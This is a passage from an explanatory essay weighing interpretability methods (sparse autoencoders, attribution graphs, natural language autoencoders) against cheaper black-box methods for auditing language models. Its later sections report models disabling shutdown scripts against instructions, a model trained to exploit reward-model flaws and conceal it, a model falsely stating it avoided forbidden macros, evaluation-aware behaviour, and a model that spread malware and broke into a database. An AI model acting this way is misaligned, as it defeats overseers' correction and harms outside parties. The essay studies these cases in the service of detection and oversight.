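| Use a smaller language model | 3 | 80% |

### Converting the loss into training compute

A rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.2 looks small, but developers pay a great deal for improvements of that size. As a rough rule, a model's loss falls as a power of the computation its developer spends on training:

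*L = aC⁻ᵅ*

*C* is the amount of computation, *a* sets the scale and *α* determines how quickly the loss falls. If an explanation raises the loss from *L* to *L₁*, the model now predicts as well as one that had only a fraction of the training:

*C₁/C = (L/L₁)^(1/α)*

With an exponent of 0.05, a 10% rise in loss corresponds to (1/1.1)²⁰, or about 0.15, of the original computation. The explanation that recovered 98% of the loss therefore leaves a model that performs as if it had been trained with about 15% of that computation.

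The result depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.1, the same rise in loss would correspond to 39% of the computation. Real curves also flatten out, because some of the loss comes from text that nobody could predict. If 1.5 of the original loss of 2.0 were unavoidable and the rest fell with an exponent of 0.15, the explanation would be equivalent to about 11% of the computation, which, like the other two estimates, is far below 98%.

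### The 2023 dialogue about how much is enough

This way of judging explanations goes back at least to *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, December 2023), in which the participants debated how good an explanation has to be. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, were sceptical of the field's progress. Neel Nanda defended it, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, moderated.

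One disagreement was about induction heads, the attention components behind the repeated-string circuit that continues "Mr D" with "urs". Shlegeris claimed that they don't exist, meaning that "it continues repeated strings" poorly explains what any component does. He guessed that replacing such a component with a short program that did only this would recover 10–20% of the loss, compared with replacing the component's output with its average. Greenblatt thought this was about right, based on Redwood's experiments. Nanda had never believed that these components only continued repeated strings, and he listed several variants of the behaviour, such as matching longer passages. He saw the components as evidence that models have some structure that people can find, which might not have been the case.

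Nanda's best example of a well-explained component was an attention component in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. It performs "copy suppression", lowering the probability of a word the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. Researchers he supervised restricted the component to roughly this behaviour, and it kept 77% of its effect on the loss. When they also let it find the word using only the information they thought mattered, the figure fell to 30–40%. Shlegeris didn't consider that a complete explanation, and said the standard might have to be "many nines of reliability".

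Greenblatt proposed that an explanation of a large model should recover about 99% of its performance. He reasoned that people mainly need to understand what separates a powerful model from a weak one, and that this difference is a small part of the total loss. Even GPT-2 Small gets most of the way to GPT-4's performance when the baseline is a model with its activations averaged out. He estimated that an explanation would do no better than GPT-3.5 if it recovered less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, measured from a baseline of simple word statistics. He said he should double-check the numbers. If he was roughly right, an explanation that recovered 90% might cover only grammar, common phrases and other harmless abilities.

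Nanda found the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling but wasn't convinced that anyone needs 99%. He expects models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in messy ways, so he would be notably less optimistic about the field if 99% were required. He also thought most of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 comes from a few crucial places where only GPT-4 gets the answer right.

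Suppose a weak model matches a strong one on 980 of every 1,000 tokens, and its loss is higher by 5 on each of the other 20, so its average loss is 0.1 higher. An explanation of the strong model gets those 20 tokens exactly right but is slightly wrong on the others, which adds about 0.1 to the loss on each. Its average loss is also about 0.1 higher. Converting loss to compute would give the explanation about the same score as the weak model, even though it captures everything that separates the two models. Another explanation with the same average loss could fail on exactly those 20 tokens. Nanda is therefore right that a score below 98% doesn't prove that an explanation has missed the important parts, but such a score is no reason to think the explanation has captured them either.

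The two sides also disagreed about what causes the loss in performance. Nanda suspected that crude experimental methods cause some of it, since replacing one component's output can push the rest of the model into states that don't occur in normal use. Shlegeris saw no reason to think so, because the obvious reason for a replacement to perform badly is that the explanation is wrong. Greenblatt was open in principle to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, which could distinguish the two possibilities but might also hide real gaps in the explanation.

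Nanda suggested measuring how much of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-2 an explanation covers. Shlegeris answered that this only rescales the score, like choosing another row of the table above, and that people would still have to decide what score is high enough. He proposed a more demanding test, in which researchers extract an explanation from a large model and give it to a small model that is much worse at some task. If the small model then gets 80% of the way to the large model's performance, the explanation must contain something the small model lacked. Greenblatt expected this to be far harder than anything the field had done.

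They agreed that ruling out deception by listing every feature in a model would require explaining nearly all of it. Nanda thought it would take something like 99.9%.

### What bigger dictionaries bought

Six months after the dialogue, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) measured what larger SAEs achieve. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, they trained SAEs on GPT-4 with up to 16 million dictionary items. Their design keeps the *k* strongest items for each token and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalising the use of many items. This makes it easy to compare dictionaries of different sizes.

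They then fitted a formula for the reconstruction error, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE fails to reproduce. For *k* = 32 and a dictionary of *n* items, it works out at about

*error = 1.49 × n⁻⁰·¹⁶³ + 0.20*

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't. In the table, each dictionary is 16 times as large as the one before. The last column is calculated assuming that an AI model labels each item for a fifth of a cent.

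| Dictionary items | Variation left unexplained | Gain over the previous row | Cost of the new labels per percentage point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66,000 | 44.5% | | |
| 1 million | 35.6% | 8.9 points | $220 |
| 17 million | 29.9% | 5.7 points | $5,500 |
| 268 million | 26.3% | 3.6 points | $139,000 |

The last row is an extrapolation, since OpenAI trained nothing that large. Plotted against the number of items, the error would drop steeply at first and then level off towards 20% without reaching it. By this measure, returns diminish severely, because each row gains about two thirds as many percentage points as the one before and needs 16 times as many new labels. The number of new labels needed per percentage point therefore rises 25-fold at each step.

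Computation rises faster than the number of items, *n*. Gao and colleagues found that a larger SAE also needs more training text, in proportion to about *n*⁰·⁶⁵ for GPT-4. If the work per token grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary, total computation grows as *n*¹·⁶⁵. To halve the part of the error that can shrink, OpenAI would need about 71 times as many items and 1,100 times as much computation. Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs to reach the lowest error for a fixed amount of computation, without training them to convergence. This uses less computation, but the error still followed a power law with a floor.

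Allowing more active items reduces the error more than enlarging the dictionary does, and takes less computation. According to the formula, going from 32 active items to 128 in the 17-million-item dictionary would cut the error from 29.9% to 23.1%, a larger reduction than the 268-million-item dictionary would bring. But someone who wants to understand a single token would then have to read 128 labels instead of 32.

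Within the GPT-4 family, larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. A team that keeps its dictionary the same size from one generation of models to the next will probably explain less of each new model.

The pattern also appears outside GPT-4. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied the same kind of SAE to embeddings of astrophysics and machine learning papers, which are lists of numbers that summarise each text's meaning. The error fell as a power of the number of items, with an exponent of 0.12 to 0.18, and as a power of computation, with an exponent of 0.11 to 0.16. At those rates, halving the error takes about 50 to 320 times as many items. A later survey, *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), still relies on the 2024 measurements to describe SAEs,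 and notes that the power law holds only when few items are active.

OpenAI also ran the test that Greenblatt had wanted on its largest SAE, which replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4. Measured against zeroed activations, the SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss. With the SAE in place, however, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computation. Replacing the activations at many layers would probably make the predictions worse, because the errors would accumulate.

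### Why a lower error isn't always a better explanation

A dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues describe an infinitely large dictionary with a separate item for every possible list of activations. It needs only one active item per token and makes no errors, but it merely catalogues everything the model could do. Larger dictionaries may score better partly because they are closer to this extreme, so even the modest improvements in the table could overstate what researchers have learned.

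The labels are another weak point. Gao and colleagues cite a neuron from an earlier study that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation that it activated on every "stop" got a high score under that study's automatic method, because it covered every real activation and the method hardly penalised false positives. This kind of error becomes more serious as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific. OpenAI's researchers also found that many of the activations they sampled, especially in GPT-4, didn't yet fit a single clear meaning.

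They tried to measure both problems at once by predicting how strongly each feature activates from its explanation alone, feeding those predictions through the SAE and checking the model's loss. The explanations were simple patterns of tokens. For GPT-2 Small, the resulting loss was better than that of a model that predicts each token only from the one before it, and larger dictionaries helped. This is a much stricter test than ordinary loss recovered, because a feature that nobody can describe doesn't improve the score.

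Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, raised a deeper objection in the comments on the 2023 dialogue. He imagined a model that draws animals using fifty variables, such as furriness, size and tail length. An SAE trained on its activations might find features for giraffes and elephants, and a larger SAE might find one for fat giraffes. These features would match the drawings, but the part of the model that draws has no concept of a giraffe. Researchers would need the fifty variables to understand how it works or whether it could draw a unicorn. A larger SAE would have a lower error but take them further from the right answer.

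Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that language models differ from the animal-drawing model because they can perform a huge number of tasks but do only about one at a time. A dictionary that has to cover all of them has no room for a thousand entries on kinds of giraffe, so it may capture the underlying variables after all. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, reported that he, Aaron Mueller and David Bau had trained SAEs on a small language model and on a copy with randomised weights. If SAEs merely found patterns in the text, the copy should have produced good features too. Its features looked much worse, and the most interesting ones just responded to particular tokens. This is good evidence that SAEs pick up something the model has learned, but they could still describe it in the wrong terms, as they could with Bushnaq's animal-drawing model.

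### The part that doesn't shrink

If an SAE's error has a floor only because its dictionary is too small, a larger dictionary should eventually find the missing features and remove the floor. But Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that some of the error doesn't fit this explanation. They studied hundreds of published SAEs for two of Google's Gemma 2 models and one of Meta's Llama models. For each token, they took the difference between the real activations and the SAE's reconstruction, then tried to predict it from the activations with a linear formula, which multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

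The formula predicted 15% to 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE, and often about half. The predictable part probably includes features that the SAE hasn't learned yet, and it shrank as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same over several orders of magnitude of dictionary size when the number of active items was fixed. At some other layers it fell somewhat, although there were fewer SAEs to compare.

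As a hypothetical example, an SAE might leave 30% of the variation unexplained, with half of that error predictable and half not. If each larger dictionary halves the predictable part and leaves the rest unchanged, the total falls from 30% to 22.5%, then 18.75%, then 16.9%, but never below 15%. Someone who saw only the first two results could easily expect the error to keep falling to zero.

Engels and colleagues checked whether the two parts differ by training a new SAE on each. The one for the unpredictable part left 59% of its variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automatic test of interpretability. These differences are small, but the unpredictable part damaged the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so it isn't harmless noise.

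The researchers tried two ways to reduce the error. A slower method of choosing which dictionary items to use cut the total error by 3–5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. Information from SAEs on earlier parts of the network explained up to about 10% of the total error. They also found that large SAEs struggle with mostly the same tokens as small ones, so a team can use a small SAE to predict where a large one will do badly. They concluded that SAEs could still improve, but that making them "better, not just bigger" was the way to do it.

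The steep rise in the resources needed is therefore specific to one method. If a different method could represent the part of the error that this one struggles to reduce, the resources needed might fall before rising again. Researchers have since tried other approaches, including new audits of individual neurons and models designed to have simpler circuits.

### Explaining one answer at a time

In 2025 Anthropic tried instead to explain what happens inside a model when it answers one particular prompt, using a method from the paper *Circuit Tracing*. Researchers first train a replacement model, which imitates the original but uses interpretable features in place of the neurons in its feed-forward steps. They run both models on the same prompt and draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They then remove connections that made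 little difference and group related features by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using a replacement model with 30 million features. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. To check this in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model had evidently used Texas as an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin.

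The researchers who invented the method said it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own rough judgement, and they chose the published examples from the successes. Even a successful graph captures only a small fraction of what the model does. Wherever the replacement model differs from the original, the graph contains an "error node" for influence that nobody can interpret. The graph also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word instead of another. In rhyming poems, the researchers found features for words the model planned to use in about half the poems. They couldn't tell whether the model had planned nothing in the others or their tool had missed the planning.

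Interpreting each graph also takes skilled labour. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits, even for prompts of tens of words. If every attempt took three hours and a quarter of them succeeded, each satisfying account would take 12 hours. Ten people each working 1,500 hours a year would produce 1,250 accounts a year, while a popular chatbot may handle millions of conversations a day.

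Longer texts are even harder to explain. When a model reasons for thousands of words, the text has about a hundred times as many tokens as these prompts, and so about ten thousand times as many pairs of tokens between which information could flow. Most of those connections won't matter, but researchers still have to find the ones that do. Anthropic expects to need better methods and perhaps help from AI systems.

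Effort grows differently for attribution graphs than for SAEs. Once the replacement model exists, graphing each new prompt takes roughly the same effort. Returns will diminish only if researchers learn less from later graphs, for example because they keep finding the same circuits. The effort per graph could also fall. In May 2025 Anthropic released software that lets anyone produce attribution graphs for openly available models, with an interactive version on Neuronpedia. Other groups therefore don't have to build the tools themselves, but a person still has to interpret each graph.

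### Can anyone explain a terabyte?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue more generally, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that no improvement in tools will be enough. They point out that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, developers could probably have built a far simpler model. They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, so he shares the field's concerns.

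This is a convincing argument that a complete explanation cannot fit in one paragraph. A model may store millions of separate facts, such as the birthplaces of minor politicians, that cannot be derived from any general rule. At 20 bytes each, a million such facts would fill 20 megabytes, or 20,000 one-kilobyte paragraphs.

But people rarely understand anything complicated by holding all of it in mind. An engineer who maintains a large program reads the parts relevant to the problem and relies on an index for the rest. Nobody has written the 100-million-word explanation of a trillion-weight model mentioned earlier, but it would fill only about 0.6 gigabytes, which an AI system could search.

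A short explanation also need not imply a simpler model. For example, a printed telephone directory lists people alphabetically by surname, with a number next to each. That sentence explains how the directory works, but nobody could use it to print a shorter one, because it leaves out all the numbers. It still lets a reader find a number quickly and predict that a person who changes their surname will move to a different page. A short account of how a model retrieves facts could be useful in the same way without containing the facts themselves.

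The argument about rare cases is harder to answer. Compression keeps the general patterns and drops the exceptions, and Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the risks often lie in the exceptions. If an explanation consisted of rules, with the first covering half of all conversations and each further rule covering half of what remains, ten rules would cover 99.9%. A company with 10 million conversations a day would still have almost 9,800 unexplained each day, and an eleventh rule would cover only half of those. That rule would add very little to the number of conversations explained, but it could be worth more than the first ten together if all the dangerous conversations are among those the first ten miss.

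A team that runs an SAE can calculate its error on every token and have a person review the cases where the explanation fits badly. The error doesn't show what the model was doing in those cases, though, and the team could still miss a dangerous mechanism that changes the activations too little to produce a large error.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record, including a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The study took months to find a group of components involved in one task, and those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Anthropic's figure of a few hours per prompt is much lower, but the two aren't directly comparable. The Chinchilla team wanted to explain a whole task, while Anthropic's figure covers single prompts and leaves out the work of building the replacement model. Tools may have become much faster while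 general explanations still take about as much work as before.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, answers the general argument from complexity without naming Hendrycks and Hiscott. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and he notes that biologists haven't given up. He accepts that current methods may not be the right ones and treats this as a reason to look for better ones.

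As Potts says, researchers have far better access to a network than biologists have to a brain, but this makes experiments easier to run without making the explanation any shorter. People designed the architecture and the training procedure, but not the mechanisms that need explaining. His comparison with biology is still useful, because it shows that some questions about a complex system have short answers. Biologists can trace sickle cell disease to a change in a single gene, even though they have no complete description of a human cell.

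An explanation that answers only one question could be short even if the model is enormous. A rejected mortgage applicant, for example, might want to know whether their address affected the decision. The Dallas graph is an explanation of this kind. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Greenblatt considered a similar hope, that researchers could explain more than 98% of only the components that matter for safety. He doubted that this would be much easier than explaining the whole model, because those components take their inputs from many others. The features for Texas are easy to describe, but a full account of when they activate might involve every city, river and football team that the model associates with the state.

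Someone also has to think of the question. A lender will ask about addresses because regulators and applicants ask about them. But if a mechanism activates on one text in a million, nobody will ask for a trace of it unless one of those texts has already drawn attention.

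## Does it do useful work that cheaper methods cannot?

A partial explanation of a model is still worth having if it helps someone find or fix a fault. Many interpretability papers demonstrate such a use, but far fewer show that interpretability did the job better than a method that needs fewer resources. Where researchers have made this comparison, the result has depended a good deal on whether they already knew what they were looking for.

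### What a fair comparison requires

Suppose a company builds a detector from SAE features to spot users who are trying to build weapons, and tests it on 1,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful. It catches 90 of the harmful ones and raises few false alarms. If a list of suspicious keywords does just as well, the SAE has added nothing. Without a baseline like this, the test shows only that the task can be done, and the task may be easy.

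The baseline has to be a serious attempt. Researchers may spend months tuning their own method and an afternoon on the baseline, and that difference in effort alone can produce a performance gap. Both methods should get the same training examples and a similar budget, counting a share of the SAE's training cost. Researchers should also test both on inputs unlike the training examples. A detector trained on blunt requests may miss a request hidden inside a story, and the company most wants to catch users who disguise what they are asking for.

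A method can perform worse than an alternative and still be useful, because it may catch cases that the alternative misses. The best test therefore compares a team that has the new method in its toolkit with a team that doesn't.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple methods

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). The team trained detectors for harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on prompts unlike the training data. They had hoped that a detector built from a few readable sparse autoencoder (SAE) features would handle unfamiliar prompts better than an ordinary linear probe. But the probe did almost perfectly on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20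 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations. This probe also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the reconstruction had apparently lost information that mattered for the task. The SAE's one contribution was to expose accidental patterns in the training data. The team cleaned these up, which helped the linear probe. This biases the comparison slightly against SAEs, although the team thought it could have found the patterns in other ways.

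*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) widened the test to 113 classification datasets. It focused on conditions where readable features ought to help: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test inputs that differ from the training inputs. For each dataset, the researchers used a validation set to choose the best method, once from a toolkit of ordinary methods and once from the same toolkit with SAE probes added. SAE probes won on some datasets, but adding them to the toolkit brought no consistent improvement. Comparing whole toolkits matters because any method tried on 113 datasets will win on a few by luck, and those wins alone would make it look useful. SAEs also looked promising for finding mislabelled examples, but simpler methods gave similar results.

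*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering as well as detection, using 500 concepts from the labels of published SAE features for two Gemma 2 models. The detection score was the chance that a method rates a text containing the concept above a text without it, so guessing gets 0.5. SAEs averaged about 0.70. A much simpler method, which subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, got about 0.94. For steering, a language model rated answers from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89, and SAEs scored about 0.17. Potts, a co-author of the paper, defends the field against its sceptics.

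*AxBench* partly measures the quality of the labels. If a feature's label says "bread" but the feature really responds to recipes, the SAE fails the test even though the feature may be good. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found a related problem in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. Many features respond to a concept in the input but don't make the model write about it. Discarding those features improved SAE steering two- to threefold, which made it competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. But even three times 0.17 is only about 0.5, still well short of prompting.

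Nanda, Smith and colleagues mention another partial exception in their December 2025 explanation of DeepMind's change of approach. Nguyen and colleagues had found that SAE features made better detectors of personal information, except when all the text was in English. Nanda, Smith and colleagues still concluded that someone with a clear target is better off building a dataset of examples than looking for the right SAE feature. They thought SAEs were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals for whether a model knows facts about a person.

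### When reading the reasoning was enough

The same team gives a good example of a problem that needed no white-box method. In some experiments, a model is working through maths problems on a computer when it learns that the computer will shut down before it finishes. The model can disable the shutdown script, and sometimes does, even when told to allow the shutdown. This can easily look like an instinct for self-preservation.

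DeepMind's researchers started with the simplest method, reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning. The model seemed confused because it had been told both to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown, and it couldn't do both. The researchers tested this explanation by changing the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute priority. Gemini then complied every time, and they ended the investigation. An SAE or a circuit analysis would have taken far more work on a model of that size, and there was little left to explain.

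Their explanation was also better tested than many white-box ones, because it made a prediction that could easily have failed. But it applies to Gemini, and Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. DeepMind's team suspects that models specialised for programming treat the script as another puzzle to solve, but it can't look inside a competitor's models to check.

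Black-box methods also did well at extracting secret knowledge from test models. Nanda, Smith and colleagues report that the most effective method was to write the opening of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and let the model continue.

### A hidden objective and four teams

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes the planted-flaw exercise that Amodei cites. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. The researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained Claude to exploit many of these flaws and to keep quiet about it. The resulting model tried to please reward models instead of users.

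Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded, using a mixture of SAEs, searches through the training data and conversations designed to provoke odd behaviour. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, failed.

The fourth team lacked both the training data and the weights, so the result can't show how much access to the weights helped. Nanda, Smith and colleagues, who admire the study, note that a small fraction of the data was obviously suspicious documents, so some of the solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search". An SAE can help with such a search because a feature for reward models will activate on documents about them. But if a model picked up a bad goal by accident, its training data would probably not contain documents describing that goal.

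Later researchers repeated the exercise with AI agents as the auditors, which allows many more trials. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 56 models with planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, particularly ones that had another model write a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own gave the agent no advantage. Better tools don't necessarily improve an audit, since the auditor still has to decide which results to trust and what to try next.

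### Steering a model that recognises tests

Prompting easily beat the other methods in *AxBench*, where the model was unlikely to resist the instructions. It helps less when the problem is that the model detects it is being tested.

According to Nanda, Smith and colleagues, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% when Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model had also become much better at recognising tests, so it may have behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic reported in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model, that Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations that represented awareness of being evaluated and subtracted it during the tests. The measured rate of misalignment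 rose to roughly 8%.

The obvious simpler method would be to write more realistic tests. DeepMind's team notes that Sonnet 4.5 could recognise text written by a language model, which rules out most easy ways of writing such tests. The team couldn't think of any alternative it expected to beat steering. This makes the audit one of the strongest cases for a white-box method, because a standard safety test had stopped working and steering partly restored it.

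The figure of 8% could still be misleading. The direction might contain something besides awareness of tests, such as a concept related to misbehaviour, and subtracting it could then produce misalignment that Sonnet would never have shown in real use. DeepMind's team doubts that this happened but thinks researchers should check for it. Steering can also damage a model's training. In experiments on several families of models, steering in a random direction raised the rate at which they complied with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Random directions are therefore an essential control, and Anthropic's system card includes them.

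SAEs played a smaller part. Anthropic compared the features active on its alignment tests early and late in training and found that those for fake or suspicious content had grown stronger, which pointed to the problem. For the steering, SAE features did no better than directions that researchers found by contrasting two sets of prompts, a method that requires no dictionary.

### Explanations in plain English

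A steering direction or a probe helps only after someone suspects a particular problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool for use earlier in an investigation. Kantamneni also led the 2025 study that found little use for SAE probes.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a list of activations and writes a few paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to recover the original numbers. Training pushes both to minimise

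*‖h − R(V(h))‖²*

where *h* is the list of activations, *V* is the verbaliser and *R* is the reconstructor. If the text leaves out something important, the reconstruction suffers. Nothing in the formula requires the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore begin by training the verbaliser on ordinary summaries of text, and they penalise it for straying too far from normal language. The finished NLAs reproduce 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

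Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The transcripts showed only the sudden switch. The NLA's text suggested that Opus was already treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The word "vodka" in one prompt might have explained this, but Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". They guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and then found such examples.

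This is close to the strongest confirmation possible, because the explanation led to a fault in the training data that anyone with the data could inspect. But a short program that flagged mismatched languages would have found the same examples with very little compute. The NLA's contribution was the idea of what to look for. Its value depends on how long the team would have taken to think of it unaided, which no experiment has measured.

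Opus also misreported a tool's output. The researchers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's text indicated that Opus had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, in which a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The NLA's text also mentioned deception, but only at the point where Opus wrote the answer. The researchers took this to mean that Opus had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive. A transcript alone could not have distinguished between these two explanations, which call for different remedies.

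In the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, a task forbade the use of macros, which are shortcuts in a program. Mythos Preview used one anyway and added a line of code stating that it hadn't. The NLA's text described this as a way to mislead a grader, although nothing the model wrote mentioned one. The researchers then studied a simpler case, in which Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number but saw a hint that even numbers earned a reward. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's text so that even numbers brought a penalty, converted the edited text back into activations, and steered Opus with the resulting difference in activations. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often than when steered in a random direction.

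### How far to trust the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs often produced false claims about the input, and that these didn't become rarer with training. In one example, the output included a false claim that a text about Korean history mentioned a particular chronicle. Claims were more reliable when they concerned a text's general theme rather than its details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

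Those checks work because a researcher can compare the claim with the text, which isn't possible when the claim is that a model secretly believes it is being tested. The researchers instead varied conditions that should affect such a belief. NLA outputs indicated awareness of being tested more often on tests than on real conversations, and less often after the researchers rewrote tests to be more realistic. This held even when the model wrote almost nothing about being tested.

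The comparison with real conversations is demanding because the researchers took explanations at 50 points in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if a grading model flagged any of them. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of explanations, independently of each other, it would flag 39% of transcripts that showed no test awareness. It flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. With only 50 sessions, the true rate is uncertain, but the method clearly doesn't flag transcripts indiscriminately.

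Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to AI agents auditing the 2025 model with the hidden objective. These agents found the cause of its behaviour more often than agents with other tools. They could succeed without seeing the training data, which answers the main objection to the original game, at least for this model. In *AuditBench*, by contrast, black-box tools did better, though the two studies used different tools and models.

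Some of the other NLA tests don't help compare NLAs with cheaper methods. One set checks whether the NLA's text reveals things like a user's occupation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model that just read the original input would probably do well on all of these tests, and they use them only to track an NLA's progress during training. NLAs also need a lot of compute, because the verbaliser is as large as the model it describes and the reconstructor is around two thirds as large. A fair comparison would let the black-box team use the same amount of compute on extra prompts and repeated runs.

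### Reading single concepts

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a simpler tool for the same stage of an investigation. Anthropic introduced it in a 2026 paper on what is now called the J-space, a small set of concepts that are active in a model and that it could put into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many tokens to estimate which words the model is more likely to produce later because of a given set of activations in the middle of the network. In the Dallas example, the lens might show "Texas" before the model has written anything.

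The paper reported that changing these concepts changes the result of multi-step reasoning. This is a stronger check than finding that a word on the list looks plausible. However, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the lens is noisy because some tokens contribute very poor estimates that corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate table to each and learns which clusters to ignore. It revealed intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses. Those lenses were also white-box tools, so the result shows that lenses are improving, but not that they work better than asking the model to explain its steps.

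### What the internals added to two investigations

Anthropic's 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems shows how white-box and black-box evidence compare when something has gone wrong. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which Claude was supposed to have no internet access but had it because of a configuration error. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a company's database.

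Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. When Anthropic tested one of its new automated monitors on the transcript, the monitor also accepted the claim that the environment was simulated and missed the attack. Both errors support the case for examining a model's internals.

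But most of the correction came from black-box experiments. The investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified only about 1% as real. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly but didn't do so during the task.

The investigators also reran the transcript from points they chose, with altered evidence. When they added stronger signs of a real network just before Mythos 5 committed to the attack, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took the harmful action stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route. A reminder of the rules made it stop 90% of the time when the reminder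 was the last thing it read, and 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

Anthropic also applied NLAs and a "template lens", which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. Anthropic treats agreement between the two methods as meaningful evidence. The two methods "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or expressed more confidence than it had internally. They also weakly suggested that another model in the incidents had rationalised the evidence so that it could carry on. These findings fit the other results, but Anthropic's main conclusions do not depend on them.

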